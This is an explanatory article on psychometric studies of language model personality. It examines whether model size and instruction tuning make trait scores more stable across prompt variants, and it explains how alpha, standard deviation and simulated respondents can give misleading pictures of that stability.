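# Do larger and instruction-tuned language models give more consistent personality scores across prompts?

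## What does it mean for a trait score to depend on the prompt?

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", that people rate for how well each one describes them. Since about 2022, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They paste a statement into a prompt (the text a model receives as input) and record the model's rating. A trait score is the average rating across all the statements for that trait. The score often changes when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reported that larger and instruction-tuned models give more reliable scores. Whether other studies agree depends partly on how each one calculates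 reliability.

### The Big Five and three questionnaires

Most of this research uses the Big Five, five broad dimensions of human personality. John and Srivastava (1999), in *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace them to the dictionary. In 1936 the psychologists Allport and Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms that can distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Cattell later reduced 4,500 trait terms to 35 variables. In 1961 Tupes and Christal reanalysed ratings from eight samples of people and repeatedly found the same five clusters of ratings that rose and fell together. Their modern names are extraversion (talkative, energetic), agreeableness (cooperative, trustful), conscientiousness (orderly, dependable), neuroticism (tense, easily upset) and openness to experience (curious, imaginative). They are called "big" because each covers many narrower characteristics.

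The Big Five therefore summarise how people describe one another in words, and Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that questionnaires built on such adjectives may suit language models for that reason. But the five clusters were found in human ratings, and a model's answers may not cluster the same way.

Studies of this question repeatedly use three questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, each a statement to rate. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, sixty per trait, from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection of over 3,000. The Short Dark Triad (SD3) has 27 items for three traits outside the Big Five: Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism (excessive self-love) and psychopathy (lack of empathy), as *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes them. All three questionnaires use a five-point Likert scale, which runs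 from strong disagreement to strong agreement or, in the IPIP-NEO, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

Some items describe the opposite of their trait. The scoring key of the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* assigns eight items to extraversion, and three of them ("is reserved", "tends to be quiet", "is sometimes shy, inhibited") are reverse-worded. Before averaging, the scorer subtracts each answer to such an item from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1. This limits the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. A respondent who answers 5 to every item gets (5×5 + 3×1)/8 = 3.5 for extraversion rather than 5. The effect is limited less for openness, where only two of the ten items are reverse-worded and the same respondent gets 4.2.

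### How a model gives an answer

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers turn these probabilities into a rating in two ways.

The more familiar way to get a rating is to extract it from the model's written reply. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) told their models to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5 and extracted the digit with a parser. They discarded the whole run of the questionnaire if even one answer was unusable.

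The alternative is to compare the answer options directly. For PaLM, a family of Google models, Serapio-García and colleagues ranked "1", "2" and so on by their probability as continuations of the prompt and took the most likely one as the answer. When they couldn't access the probabilities, they used software that restricts the output to the listed options, which gives the same answer.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer options always yields a rating, even when the model would otherwise have written a refusal or an off-topic reply. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, could not score PaLM or GPT-4 through their programming interfaces because safety training kept those models from responding to personality questionnaires. Serapio-García's team had direct access to PaLM's probabilities, so they could still get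 a rating. Whether a model gets a trait score at all can therefore depend on the scoring method.

Studies also differ in what the prompt contains besides the item being asked. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item on its own, so that no item could influence the answer to another. Tosato and colleagues mostly asked the items one after another and kept the earlier questions and answers in the prompt.

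### Base models, instruction tuning and preference training

A base model has been through only the first and longest stage of training, where it learns to predict text, so it has no particular tendency to answer questions. When Gupta and colleagues gave base models questionnaire items, the models continued with more questions, which is a reasonable prediction of what comes next in a questionnaire. Restricting the output to the five options still produces a number, but that number may reflect little more than which digit tends to follow such text.

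Instruction tuning continues a model's training on examples of instructions paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token. Flan-PaLM, for instance, is PaLM trained further on FLAN, a collection of such examples. After instruction tuning, a model asked for a rating from 1 to 5 usually gives one.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one judged better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Judges tend to favour helpful and polite answers,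 so preference training is plausibly the source of much of the assistant persona, the character that tuned models present by default. It could therefore change how high a trait score is as well as how much it varies across prompts.

Many "chat" and "instruct" models have gone through both kinds of tuning, so the difference between such a model and its base version combines the two effects. Size is easier to determine, at least when developers disclose the parameter count, which is the number of trained weights. "70B" in a model's name means 70 billion weights.

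### Changing the prompt but not the question

A prompt variant is a version of the prompt that should leave the answer as it was. Six kinds come up repeatedly:

- Item order: the same statements in a different sequence. Tosato and colleagues used 250 random orders. This can only matter if earlier items remain in the prompt.
- Paraphrase: the same statement in other words, as when "is talkative" becomes "talks a lot". The same team had a language model write 100 versions of each item, which two of the researchers checked and improved.
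- Option order: agreement first or disagreement first. Gupta and colleagues cite studies of people in which reversing the scale left personality results unchanged.
- Option labels: letters from A to E, or numbers from 1 to 5.
- Answer format: a menu of worded options, or a bare instruction to reply on a scale from 1 to 5.
- System prompt: a different wording of the standing instruction that precedes the conversation, such as the one that tells the model to be a helpful assistant.

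Many system prompts should change a model's answers. Tosato's team also told models to answer as a Buddhist monk, a teacher or a person with an antisocial profile, and a model that gave the same ratings in all three roles would be ignoring its instructions. Such a prompt is an intervention on the trait score, so a change in the score is not a sign of unreliability.

Serapio-García and colleagues placed one of 50 short self-descriptions in front of each item ("I like to garden" is part of one), and combined it with one of five introductory phrases and one of five wordings of the rating scale. The analysis treats each of the 1,250 combinations, called simulated response profiles, as if it were one respondent. Changing the introductory phrase should not alter a rating, but it is harder to say whether a fondness for gardening should.

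Gupta and colleagues took their prompts from three earlier studies by other groups, each of which had used only one. Here is a single item in condensed versions of two of those prompts:

> How accurately does this statement describe you? "I am the life of the party."
> (A) Very accurate (B) Moderately accurate (C) Neither (D) Moderately inaccurate (E) Very inaccurate

> Reply only with a number. Score the statement from 1 to 5, where 1 means agree and 5 means disagree.
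> I am the life of the party.

A person who loves parties answers A when the prompt uses A for "agree" and 1 when it uses 1, and the scorer converts both answers into a 5 for extraversion. A model that tends to choose the digit 1, whatever it stands for, also scores 5 on the second prompt. If the scale is reversed so that 1 means "disagree", the same answer gives a score of 1, at the opposite end of the extraversion scale.

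The two prompts differ in their labels, the position of the statement and whether they include a menu. A gap between their scores shows that the prompt matters, but not which of these differences caused the gap. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one feature at a time.

### What studies compute when they report consistency

The most direct measure is question-level SD, the standard deviation of a model's answers to one item across prompt variants. If $x_j$ is the answer under variant $j$, $n$ the number of variants and $\bar{x}$ the mean answer, then

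$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

Suppose a model answers an item 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 under five variants. The mean is 4, and the squared deviations are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the standard deviation (SD) is 0.63. This is the population formula; dividing by $n-1$ instead gives 0.71, a difference that matters when comparing studies with few variants. On a five-point scale, the population SD cannot exceed 2, which occurs when a model answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Tosato and colleagues compute the SD for each of the 71 items in the BFI and SD3 combined.

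Some charts of trait scores show a different spread. Gupta and colleagues draw error bars that show the standard deviation over the 60 items of a trait within one prompt. These bars measure how much the item scores differ from one another, not how much the trait score changes across prompts.

The shift in a trait score is the difference between the trait's average under one prompt variant and its average under another. It is usually smaller than the shifts in single items, because items that go up offset items that go down. How much smaller depends on the length of the questionnaire. If every item had an SD of 0.63 and the items moved independently, the SD of the trait score would be 0.63 divided by the square root of the number of items, which is about 0.22 for the eight extraversion items of the BFI and 0.08 for the sixty of the IPIP-NEO. A model can therefore look almost three times steadier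 on the longer questionnaire without answering any differently. If all the items move together, averaging does not reduce the SD.

A trait score can vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. This variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accordingly describes test-retest consistency at that setting as near-perfect. Identical scores across runs may therefore reflect the temperature setting rather than the model's dispositions. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) studies run-to-run and prompt variation separately, with one experiment on retesting and another on three ways of expressing the same items. Gupta's team used a temperature of 0.01 and Tosato's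 team mostly used 0, so that the variation they measured would come from the prompt.

Some studies report run-to-run variation as a coefficient of variation, the SD divided by the mean. On questionnaires, this coefficient can change with the scoring direction even when the answers stay the same. An SD of 0.63 around a mean of 4 gives 16%, but if the item is reverse-worded and the scorer flips it, the mean becomes 2 and the coefficient 32%. The problem is worse on scales that start at zero, because a mean near zero can make the coefficient very large. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which covers clinical as well as personality questionnaires, reports a median coefficient of 0 and a maximum of 223.6% for the model DeepSeek-R1. Five runs produce exactly that maximum, with the $n-1$ formula, when four scores are 0 and one is not.

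Internal consistency asks whether the items of one trait rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_X^2$ the variance of the respondents' total scores. Take two items and four respondents. If the answers to both items are 2, 3, 4 and 5, each item has a variance of 1.25 and the totals (4, 6, 8, 10) have a variance of 5, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2.5/5) = 1. Now rearrange the second item's answers to 3, 5, 2 and 4. Its variance is still 1.25, but the totals (5, 8, 6, 9) have a variance of only 2.5, and alpha drops to 0. When items pull against each other, alpha goes below zero.

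Alpha also rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.1 between items of equal variance, eight items give an alpha of 0.47 and sixty give 0.87. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report two other indices alongside alpha. As Gupta and colleagues point out, alpha also needs a population of respondents, whereas a language model is a single test taker. The simulated response profiles are meant to supply that population. They also allow researchers to compute convergent validity, such as the correlation between BFI extraversion and IPIP-NEO extraversion across the same profiles.

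These four quantities can give conflicting results for the same model. The table shows them for three invented models answering the eight extraversion items of the BFI at temperature 0. The alpha calculation treats each prompt variant as a respondent.

| Invented model | Question-level SD | Largest shift in trait score | Variation over repeated runs | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 3 to every item under every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
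| Always picks the first option; half the prompts list "agree strongly" first, half "disagree strongly" | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.14 |
| After flipping, answers 2 to every item under one prompt, 3 under another, then 4, then 5 | 1.12 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The model that always answers 3 is perfectly consistent, but its alpha is undefined because the formula divides by a variance of zero. A single item that never varies causes a milder problem. Serapio-García's team had to remove two such items for one of their models before computing reliability. The model that picks the first option has the largest possible SD on every item, but its trait score changes by only one point, from 3.5 to 2.5, because the reverse-worded items move in the opposite direction.

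The last model has an alpha of 1 and a trait score that varies across three of the scale's four points. Alpha treats variation that the items share as information about the respondents. That is reasonable if the four prompts describe four different people. But alpha is also 1 if the prompts differ only in how they label the options, in which case the shared variation is measurement error.

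## Where does the claim that larger, tuned models are more reliable come from?

The claim goes back to a preprint that Serapio-García and colleagues posted in 2023. The earliest version covered only PaLM models, but the team later extended the study to 18 models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The journal abstract keeps the preprint's three findings: personality scores are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations", the evidence is stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models, and prompts can push a model's scores towards a chosen profile. However, it describes the method only as "comprehensive", whereas the preprint's abstract describes it as "psychometrically valid and reliable".

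People who repeat the finding can easily drop the qualification about prompting configurations. According to St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a news item about the journal paper, smaller or base models "gave inconsistent answers". The study measured whether a model's answers to different items rose and fell together across a set of simulated people, but a reader could easily take the quote to mean that the models' answers changed from prompt to prompt.

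### Making 1,250 respondents out of one model

The researchers created 1,250 simulated response profiles by combining 50 short biographies, five openers (such as "Thinking about the statement") and five wordings of the rating scale. They sampled the biographies from PersonaChat, a crowd-sourced collection of 1,155 fictional self-descriptions, and began every prompt by telling the model to respond in a way that matched one of them. Each model answered 419 items under every profile, giving 523,750 answers per model. The items came from the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and tests of related characteristics such as mood, aggression and creativity, which supplied 75 of them. Because the researchers always took the most probable option, all the variation in these answers comes from the prompts.

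The biographies differ far more than the wordings do. One describes a person with depression and anxiety who rarely goes out, and another describes a person who parties hard in the clubs of Atlanta, so their extraversion scores should differ. The five scale wordings are nearly identical. For example, one asks the model to "rate how much you agree" and another to "rate how much you agree or disagree". All five use the numbers 1 to 5 and run from low to high. (A sample prompt in the preprint offers letters from A to E, but the full list of wordings contains no letters.) The design therefore never reverses the scale or changes the option labels, and it doesn't vary item order either.

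The team calculated three indices of reliability for each trait, Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda-6 and McDonald's omega. Lambda-6 measures how well the other items predict each item in a regression, and omega estimates how far a single common factor accounts for the scores. The team called a trait's scores acceptably reliable only if all three indices reached 0.70.

### Tuning made the larger difference

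The cleanest comparison is between PaLM 62B and Flan-PaLM 62B, which have the same parameter count but differ in instruction tuning. For the base model, alpha on the IPIP-NEO was −0.55 for conscientiousness, −0.35 for openness, 0.10 for neuroticism, 0.57 for extraversion and 0.67 for agreeableness. For the tuned model, it was 0.84 for openness and between 0.94 and 0.96 for the other four traits. The researchers report that the tuned model's three indices, averaged over traits, were all in the mid to high 0.90s.

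The other base models did no better. Alpha never exceeded 0.16 for Llama 2, Mistral 7B or Mixtral, and size didn't help: the lowest value in the study, −0.63, belongs to the largest base Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. Small tuned models beat much larger base ones. Flan-PaLM 8B was more reliable than PaLM 62B, which is nearly eight times its size, and Llama 2-Chat 7B was more reliable than Llama 2 70B. (The Llama comparison mixes two kinds of tuning, since Llama 2-Chat also went through preference training.)

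Convergent validity is measured here as the correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait. For the base models, it averaged between −0.01 and 0.05. The table shows the results for the tuned models. Its last column gives the average size of the correlations between different traits on the two questionnaires, which should be much lower than the same-trait correlations.

| Tuned model | Lowest alpha of the five traits | Correlation, same trait | Correlation, different traits |
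|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B (longer training) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
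| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The evidence for size is weaker than the evidence for tuning. Flan-PaLM improves with each increase in size. Llama 2-Chat improves from 7B to 13B. The 70B model separates the traits better than the 13B model, but does no better on alpha or on the correlation between questionnaires (the preprint gives this correlation as 0.80 in one table and 0.82 in another).

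The largest increase in reliability in the table is from Mistral 7B Instruct to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but Mixtral activates only 12.9 billion parameters for each token, less than twice as many as Mistral. Mixtral also has a different architecture, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. The exact sizes of the two GPT-4o models are not public. Mistral 7B Instruct had poor or unacceptable reliability on every trait despite its instruction tuning.

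Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that validity may level off once a model is large enough, because GPT-4o gained little over GPT-4o mini and Flan-PaLM 540B little over Flan-PaLM 62B. But a correlation can't exceed 1, so gains have to shrink as it gets close. Alpha hides even more at the top of its range. If $k$ items have equal variance, an alpha of $\alpha$ corresponds to an average correlation between items of

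$$\bar r = \frac{\alpha}{k-(k-1)\alpha}$$

Each IPIP-NEO trait has 60 items, so GPT-4o mini's alpha of 0.93 for conscientiousness corresponds to an average correlation between items of 0.18, and GPT-4o's 0.97 to one of 0.35. The researchers describe the improvement in reliability between these models as modest, but on this trait the average correlation almost doubled. Flan-PaLM 8B's alpha of 0.75 for openness, which they rate as acceptable, requires an average correlation of only 0.05.

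The last column of the table gives another reason for caution. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores for the same trait correlate at 0.84, but scores for different traits also correlate, at 0.55 on average. Some of the agreement between the questionnaires may therefore come from something all the traits share, such as how pleasant a person the biography suggests. An exploratory factor analysis, which groups items by how they vary together, also showed differences that were not visible in the alphas. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, over 72% of the items fell into the group expected from human data. For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the figure was below 45%, although its alphas were mostly above 0.90.

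The personality scores' correlations with the 11 scales of related characteristics depended mainly on tuning, and less consistently on size. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, and conscientious people tend to value achievement. Base PaLM 62B reproduced the link between agreeableness and low aggression well without any tuning. Llama 2-Chat 7B reproduced the link between conscientiousness and valuing achievement better than the larger Llama 2-Chat models, with a correlation of 0.51. Because these scales are also questionnaires, the researchers had the models write social media posts to test whether the scores predict anything besides other questionnaire answers.

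### A high alpha does not mean a stable score

In the everyday sense, a test is reliable if it gives the same score when a question is reworded slightly. Alpha can't show this when different prompts serve as the respondents, because it requires the respondents' scores to differ.

Suppose a model answers 2 to each of three items under one answer format and 4 to each under another, and half the profiles use each format. The format moves the trait score by two points, yet alpha is 1 because the items move together. Now suppose a second model gives the same set of answers, but the biography causes the jump from 2 to 4 and the format has no effect. Alpha is again 1, even though only the first model's scores depend on the format.

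In fact, a higher alpha can go with a less stable trait score. If the $k$ items of a trait each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across profiles, then rearranging the formula for alpha gives the standard deviation of the trait score:

$$\text{SD}_{\text{trait}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\alpha}}$$

Models can't be ranked by stability using alpha, because a higher alpha can go with a less stable trait score. If 60 items each have a standard deviation of 1, Llama 2 7B's alpha of 0.04 for extraversion gives a trait score with a standard deviation of 0.13. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.97 gives 0.60, because shared changes in the items don't cancel out in the average. These two figures don't estimate how stable either model is, since real models also differ in how much their single answers vary.

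Base PaLM 62B, for example, had poor alphas even though its scores barely varied. On the BFI, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its scores were identical for every trait, so at least half of the 1,250 profiles produced the same trait score. This stability has little value, since the biographies should have spread the scores out. Alpha also doesn't depend on the average score, so it doesn't reflect that several tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits.

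PaLM 62B's lambda-6 was at least 0.92 for every trait, even where alpha was negative. The researchers suggest that the model may have answered some items with nearly all 1s or all 5s, or that the items for a single trait measured different things in this model. Another possibility is that its raw answers rose and fell together regardless of what the items said. Flipping the scores of the reverse-worded items would then make them correlate negatively with the rest, which lowers alpha. Lambda-6 would stay high because a regression can predict an item just as well from one that moves in the opposite direction.

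A high alpha therefore rules out some kinds of prompt sensitivity. If one wording made a model agree more with every statement, scores on the reverse-worded items would move in the opposite direction from the others, and alpha would fall. It would also fall if the wording shifted each item's score at random. But alpha can't detect a wording that makes the model answer as a consistently more extraverted or more anxious person. Five nearly identical scale wordings probably don't have a large effect like that, so most of the shared variation in the tuned models probably comes from the biographies. That guess would be much less safe for bigger changes to the prompt, such as the reversed scales that Gupta and colleagues used, which changed the trait scores of tuned models.

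In their first experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues found that the items of a trait still varied together when all the wordings were pooled. This does not establish that the scores stayed the same from one wording to the next. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the scores were robust to the choice of opener and scale wording, so they used only one of each in a later experiment.

Convergent validity leaves that question open as well. The researchers matched the wordings across the two questionnaires, so each profile means the same thing on both. If a wording raises extraversion on both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, the rise counts as agreement between them. If the model from the example took a second questionnaire on which its answers also changed from 2 to 4 with the format, its two scores would correlate perfectly.

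### Can one model stand in for a population?

Gupta and colleagues object to the use of simulated respondents, which they compare to asking one person to take a test many times in the role of different people and then using the answers to declare the test reliable. An actor who knows how extraverts talk would give very coherent answers in each role, so the resulting alpha would reflect the actor's knowledge of people and little of the actor's own personality. They wrote this when the study covered only PaLM, but the objection still applies with more models, because each one still supplies all 1,250 of its own respondents.

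The method uses biographies because a model that always picks its most probable answer gives only one score per trait for a given prompt, and nobody can calculate a correlation from a single score. Sampling answers at random would create variation, but it would differ from item to item and wouldn't carry over from one questionnaire to the next. A biography carries over because the same simulated person can take both tests, and other researchers can reproduce it exactly. Serapio-García also argues that skipping validation is worse. He told St John's College that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

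The objection matters less if the question is whether a model can keep up an assigned character over hundreds of separate items, since simulated people are a suitable sample for testing that. The researchers mostly describe their results in these terms, as an ability to "emulate" or "synthesize" personality. On this reading the main finding isn't very surprising, because every prompt opens with an instruction to match a description, and base models have had no training in following instructions. The researchers suggest that whatever makes models better at following instructions and understanding language also improves their personality results.

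The objection is much stronger if the question is whether a model has a dependable personality of its own. Every prompt in the reliability experiment contains a biography, so the study doesn't measure how the models answer as themselves. A population for that question would have to consist of different models, just as a human population consists of different people. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask whether Big Five questionnaires capture differences between models at all.

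Even as a sample of characters, the 1,250 profiles are a smaller sample than they seem. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that the variation isn't random enough for a conventional factor analysis, because the design duplicates each biography across wordings. The same concern applies to omega, which comes from a factor analysis. If the wording had no effect, there would be 50 distinct respondents, each copied 25 times. Copying respondents doesn't change alpha or a correlation, but it makes results look far more statistically significant than they are. With 50 respondents, a correlation of 0.90 would still be clear evidence of a relationship, but one of 0.28, Mistral 7B Instruct's average, would only just be significant at the 5% level.

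### Separating the biographies from the wordings

Every biography appears with every opener and every scale wording. For each model and trait, an analyst can therefore split the variance of the trait score into three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{biography}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}$$

The last part is large if a wording raises the score for some biographies and lowers it for others. The biography share would be close to 1 if the wording hardly affected the score, and close to 0 if the biography hardly affected it. In the three-item example, the biography share is 0 when the format causes the jump and 1 when the biography causes it, but alpha is 1 in both cases.

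The raw results of each questionnaire can be downloaded from the researchers' data page, *Personality in LLMs*. A copy of the code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists the test sessions and the notebooks for the statistical analysis. If each answer can be traced to its biography and wording, an analyst could separate the effects of the two without running the models again. The analyst would average the 60 items of a trait for each profile and run a two-way analysis of variance on the resulting grid of 50 biographies by 25 wordings. Calculating alpha separately within each wording would also help, because only the biographies could then produce shared variation.

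The most direct way to measure prompt sensitivity in this data would be to average a trait's scores for each of the 25 wordings and take the difference between the highest and lowest averages. Comparing that difference across Flan-PaLM 8B, 62B and 540B would test whether size makes scores more stable under small changes of phrasing, and comparing it between PaLM 62B and its tuned version would test whether tuning does. The data doesn't cover reversed scales, letter labels or a different item order, and every score comes from a model answering as someone else.

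## Do scores vary less across prompts as models grow?

Tosato and colleagues measured this variation in their project PERSIST (Personality Stability in Synthetic Text). They gave the same questionnaires to models of many sizes, hundreds of times each, under different conditions, and found that the answers of larger models vary less. However, this finding concerns only changes in the order of the items, and only one or two of the models have more than 400 billion parameters.

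### The main result

Across 23 instruction-tuned models with public weights, from Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 405B, question-level SD fell as parameter count increased (p < 0.001). Each model answered the 71 items of the BFI and SD3 as an assistant, at temperature 0 and in 250 random orders. The models with more than 400B parameters still had SDs above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

The paper reports the direction and p-value of this relationship but not the correlation itself, so its strength is unclear. The p-value is hard to interpret because we don't know what counted as one observation. If it was a model, there were 23 observations, and reaching p = 0.001 would take a correlation of at least 0.64 in magnitude, which would be strong. If it was one item in one model, there were 1,633 observations, and a correlation of 0.08 would be enough. Even the correlation itself wouldn't show how many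 points the SD falls when model size increases tenfold, because it is a Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks.

The team also measured the models' confidence using perplexity, which for a single answer is 1 divided by the probability the model assigned to that answer. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain, and 2 means it gave its answer a probability of 50%. Perplexity had no relationship with size (p = 0.934), so the larger models weren't more certain of their answers.

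At temperature 0, an answer changes only when a new prompt makes a different option the most probable. That depends on the top option's lead in probability and on how far the prompt shifts the probabilities. If the lead doesn't grow with model size, the probabilities probably shift less in larger models. Across the study, items with higher perplexity tended to vary more (Spearman correlation 0.465), but perplexity leaves much of the variation unexplained.

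### Item order matters only if earlier items stay in the prompt

If each item were asked in a fresh conversation, shuffling the items wouldn't change any prompt. At temperature 0, every model, whatever its size, would then have an SD of 0 across the 250 orders, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

Because PERSIST mostly kept the earlier items and answers in the prompt, shuffling the items changed what preceded each one. For example, a small model that tends to repeat the last digit in its prompt would rate "is reserved" 5 after an item it rated 5, and 2 after an item it rated 2. Its rating of "is reserved" would vary a lot over 250 orders, even though the item's wording never changes. A model that ignores the earlier digits would give the same rating every time.

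The main result therefore means that preceding items and answers affect larger models less. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item alone, so their study couldn't detect this effect.

Tosato and colleagues explained only in the first turn that 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree". Later turns just asked for a number from 1 to 5, so by the end of the BFI the explanation was more than 40 questions back. Some small models may have mixed up the two ends of the scale, which would be a failure to use a long prompt and have little to do with personality. Repeating the explanation in every turn would test this.

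### Rewording and conversation history

The researchers also compared the variation across 100 paraphrases of each item with the variation from shuffling. In the four models of 50B or more, paraphrasing produced more variation than shuffling (p < 0.01). In the 19 smaller models, the difference was not significant (p = 0.244). The gap tended to widen with model size, but the correlation of 0.39 was not quite significant (p = 0.067).

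This comparison suggests that size helps less with changes of wording than with changes of order. It doesn't show that rewording affects large models more than small ones, because the increase is measured from the SD under shuffling, which affects large models less. For example, a model with an SD of 0.3 under shuffling and 0.4 under paraphrasing shows an increase of 0.1, while one with 0.8 under both shows none, yet the first model's scores vary less in both tests.

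The team measured the effect of conversation history by giving the models paraphrased items with and without the earlier questions and answers. They used paraphrases because shuffling has no effect without a history. Keeping the history greatly increased variation in the small models and reduced it in the large ones (p < 0.001 for both groups). Across all 23 models, the correlation between model size and the change in SD was −0.51.

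A feedback loop could explain both effects. If a model answers an early item differently in one run, that answer becomes part of the prompt for all the later items and can change the answers to those items. In a small model, such differences may build up as the questionnaire goes on. A large model that answers the early items the same way in nearly every run has nearly the same history each time, and its later answers can stay consistent with that history. PERSIST doesn't test this explanation. A test could replace the model's own earlier answers with a fixed set, so that differences couldn't accumulate.

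If the explanation is right, part of the large models' advantage comes from giving answers that match their earlier ones in the same session. That part would disappear when a user asks a single question in a new conversation. To check this, one could test whether SD falls with model size when each paraphrased item is presented alone. Tosato and colleagues collected and charted the data for this, but the tests they report compare the conditions with and without history and don't include a correlation between size and SD in the single-item condition.

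The results for the large group also rest on only four models. According to Tosato and colleagues, these comparisons used 284 questions, which is 71 items times four models. Having many items can produce a very small p-value even though they all come from the same four models. If each model had counted once, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the kind used here, could not have given a two-sided p-value below 0.125, even if all four models had changed in the same direction. The results are good evidence that these four models behave this way, but much weaker evidence that large models in general do.

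### Reasoning increased the variation

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Tosato and colleagues found that ratings varied more with reasoning, although one might expect a model that reasons about an item to depend less on accidental details of the prompt. In GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight OpenAI models with 20B and 120B parameters, question-level SD rose as reasoning effort went from low to medium to high. It was also higher with reasoning than without it in Qwen3, DeepSeek and two Claude models from Anthropic. Perplexity mostly fell, so the models became more confident in individual answers even though those answers varied more across runs.

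The researchers read some of the models' reasoning and found that it justified different answers in different runs. On an item such as "is reserved", a chatbot could be rated as reserved because it speaks only when spoken to, or as not reserved because it talks at length with anyone.

These runs used a temperature of 0.6, both with and without reasoning, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. Reasoning adds randomness at this temperature because the model samples every word of the argument that leads to its answer, not just the digit itself. Some of the extra variation would therefore probably appear even if the prompt never changed. Running one item order many times and subtracting the resulting variance from the variance across orders would show how much the order itself contributes.

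Larger models don't necessarily give more consistent scores in normal use. The main scaling result comes from models that answered immediately with a single digit, and turning on reasoning can reverse some of the improvement in consistency.

### Which models and which version?

The team reports 25 models in the abstract and 29 in the methods section of the conference paper. The 29 are the 23 models in the scaling analysis plus two DeepSeek models, two GPT-OSS models and two Claude models. According to the methods section, the team used the last six only in the reasoning runs, but the legends of the scaling charts also list DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters). "400B+" therefore refers to Llama 3.1 405B and perhaps DeepSeek V3. The p-values for the paraphrasing and history correlations match a sample of exactly 23 models, so the team seems to have left DeepSeek V3 out of both.

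Several results also changed between the August 2025 preprint and the paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

| Result | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| SD in models above 400B | Above 0.4 | Above 0.3 |
| Average shift from reordering | 20% of the scale | No figure |
| Paraphrasing compared with shuffling, models under 50B | Less variation (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
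| Items adapted to language models, compared with the originals | More variation (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Reasoning, original items | No significant overall change | More variation |

In both versions, SD declines with size, and history has opposite effects on small and large models. The conference paper doesn't explain the other changes. The paraphrasing result may have changed because two of the researchers checked and improved the paraphrases for the final version. A paraphrase that alters an item's meaning should alter the answer, so the quality of the paraphrases affects the result.

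The adapted items tested another possible explanation for the instability, that some statements don't apply to a language model. A model has no moods or work history, so it might answer "is depressed, blue" erratically. The team replaced such items with descriptions of a chatbot's behaviour, in this case "focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so the human content of the questionnaire doesn't fully explain the instability.

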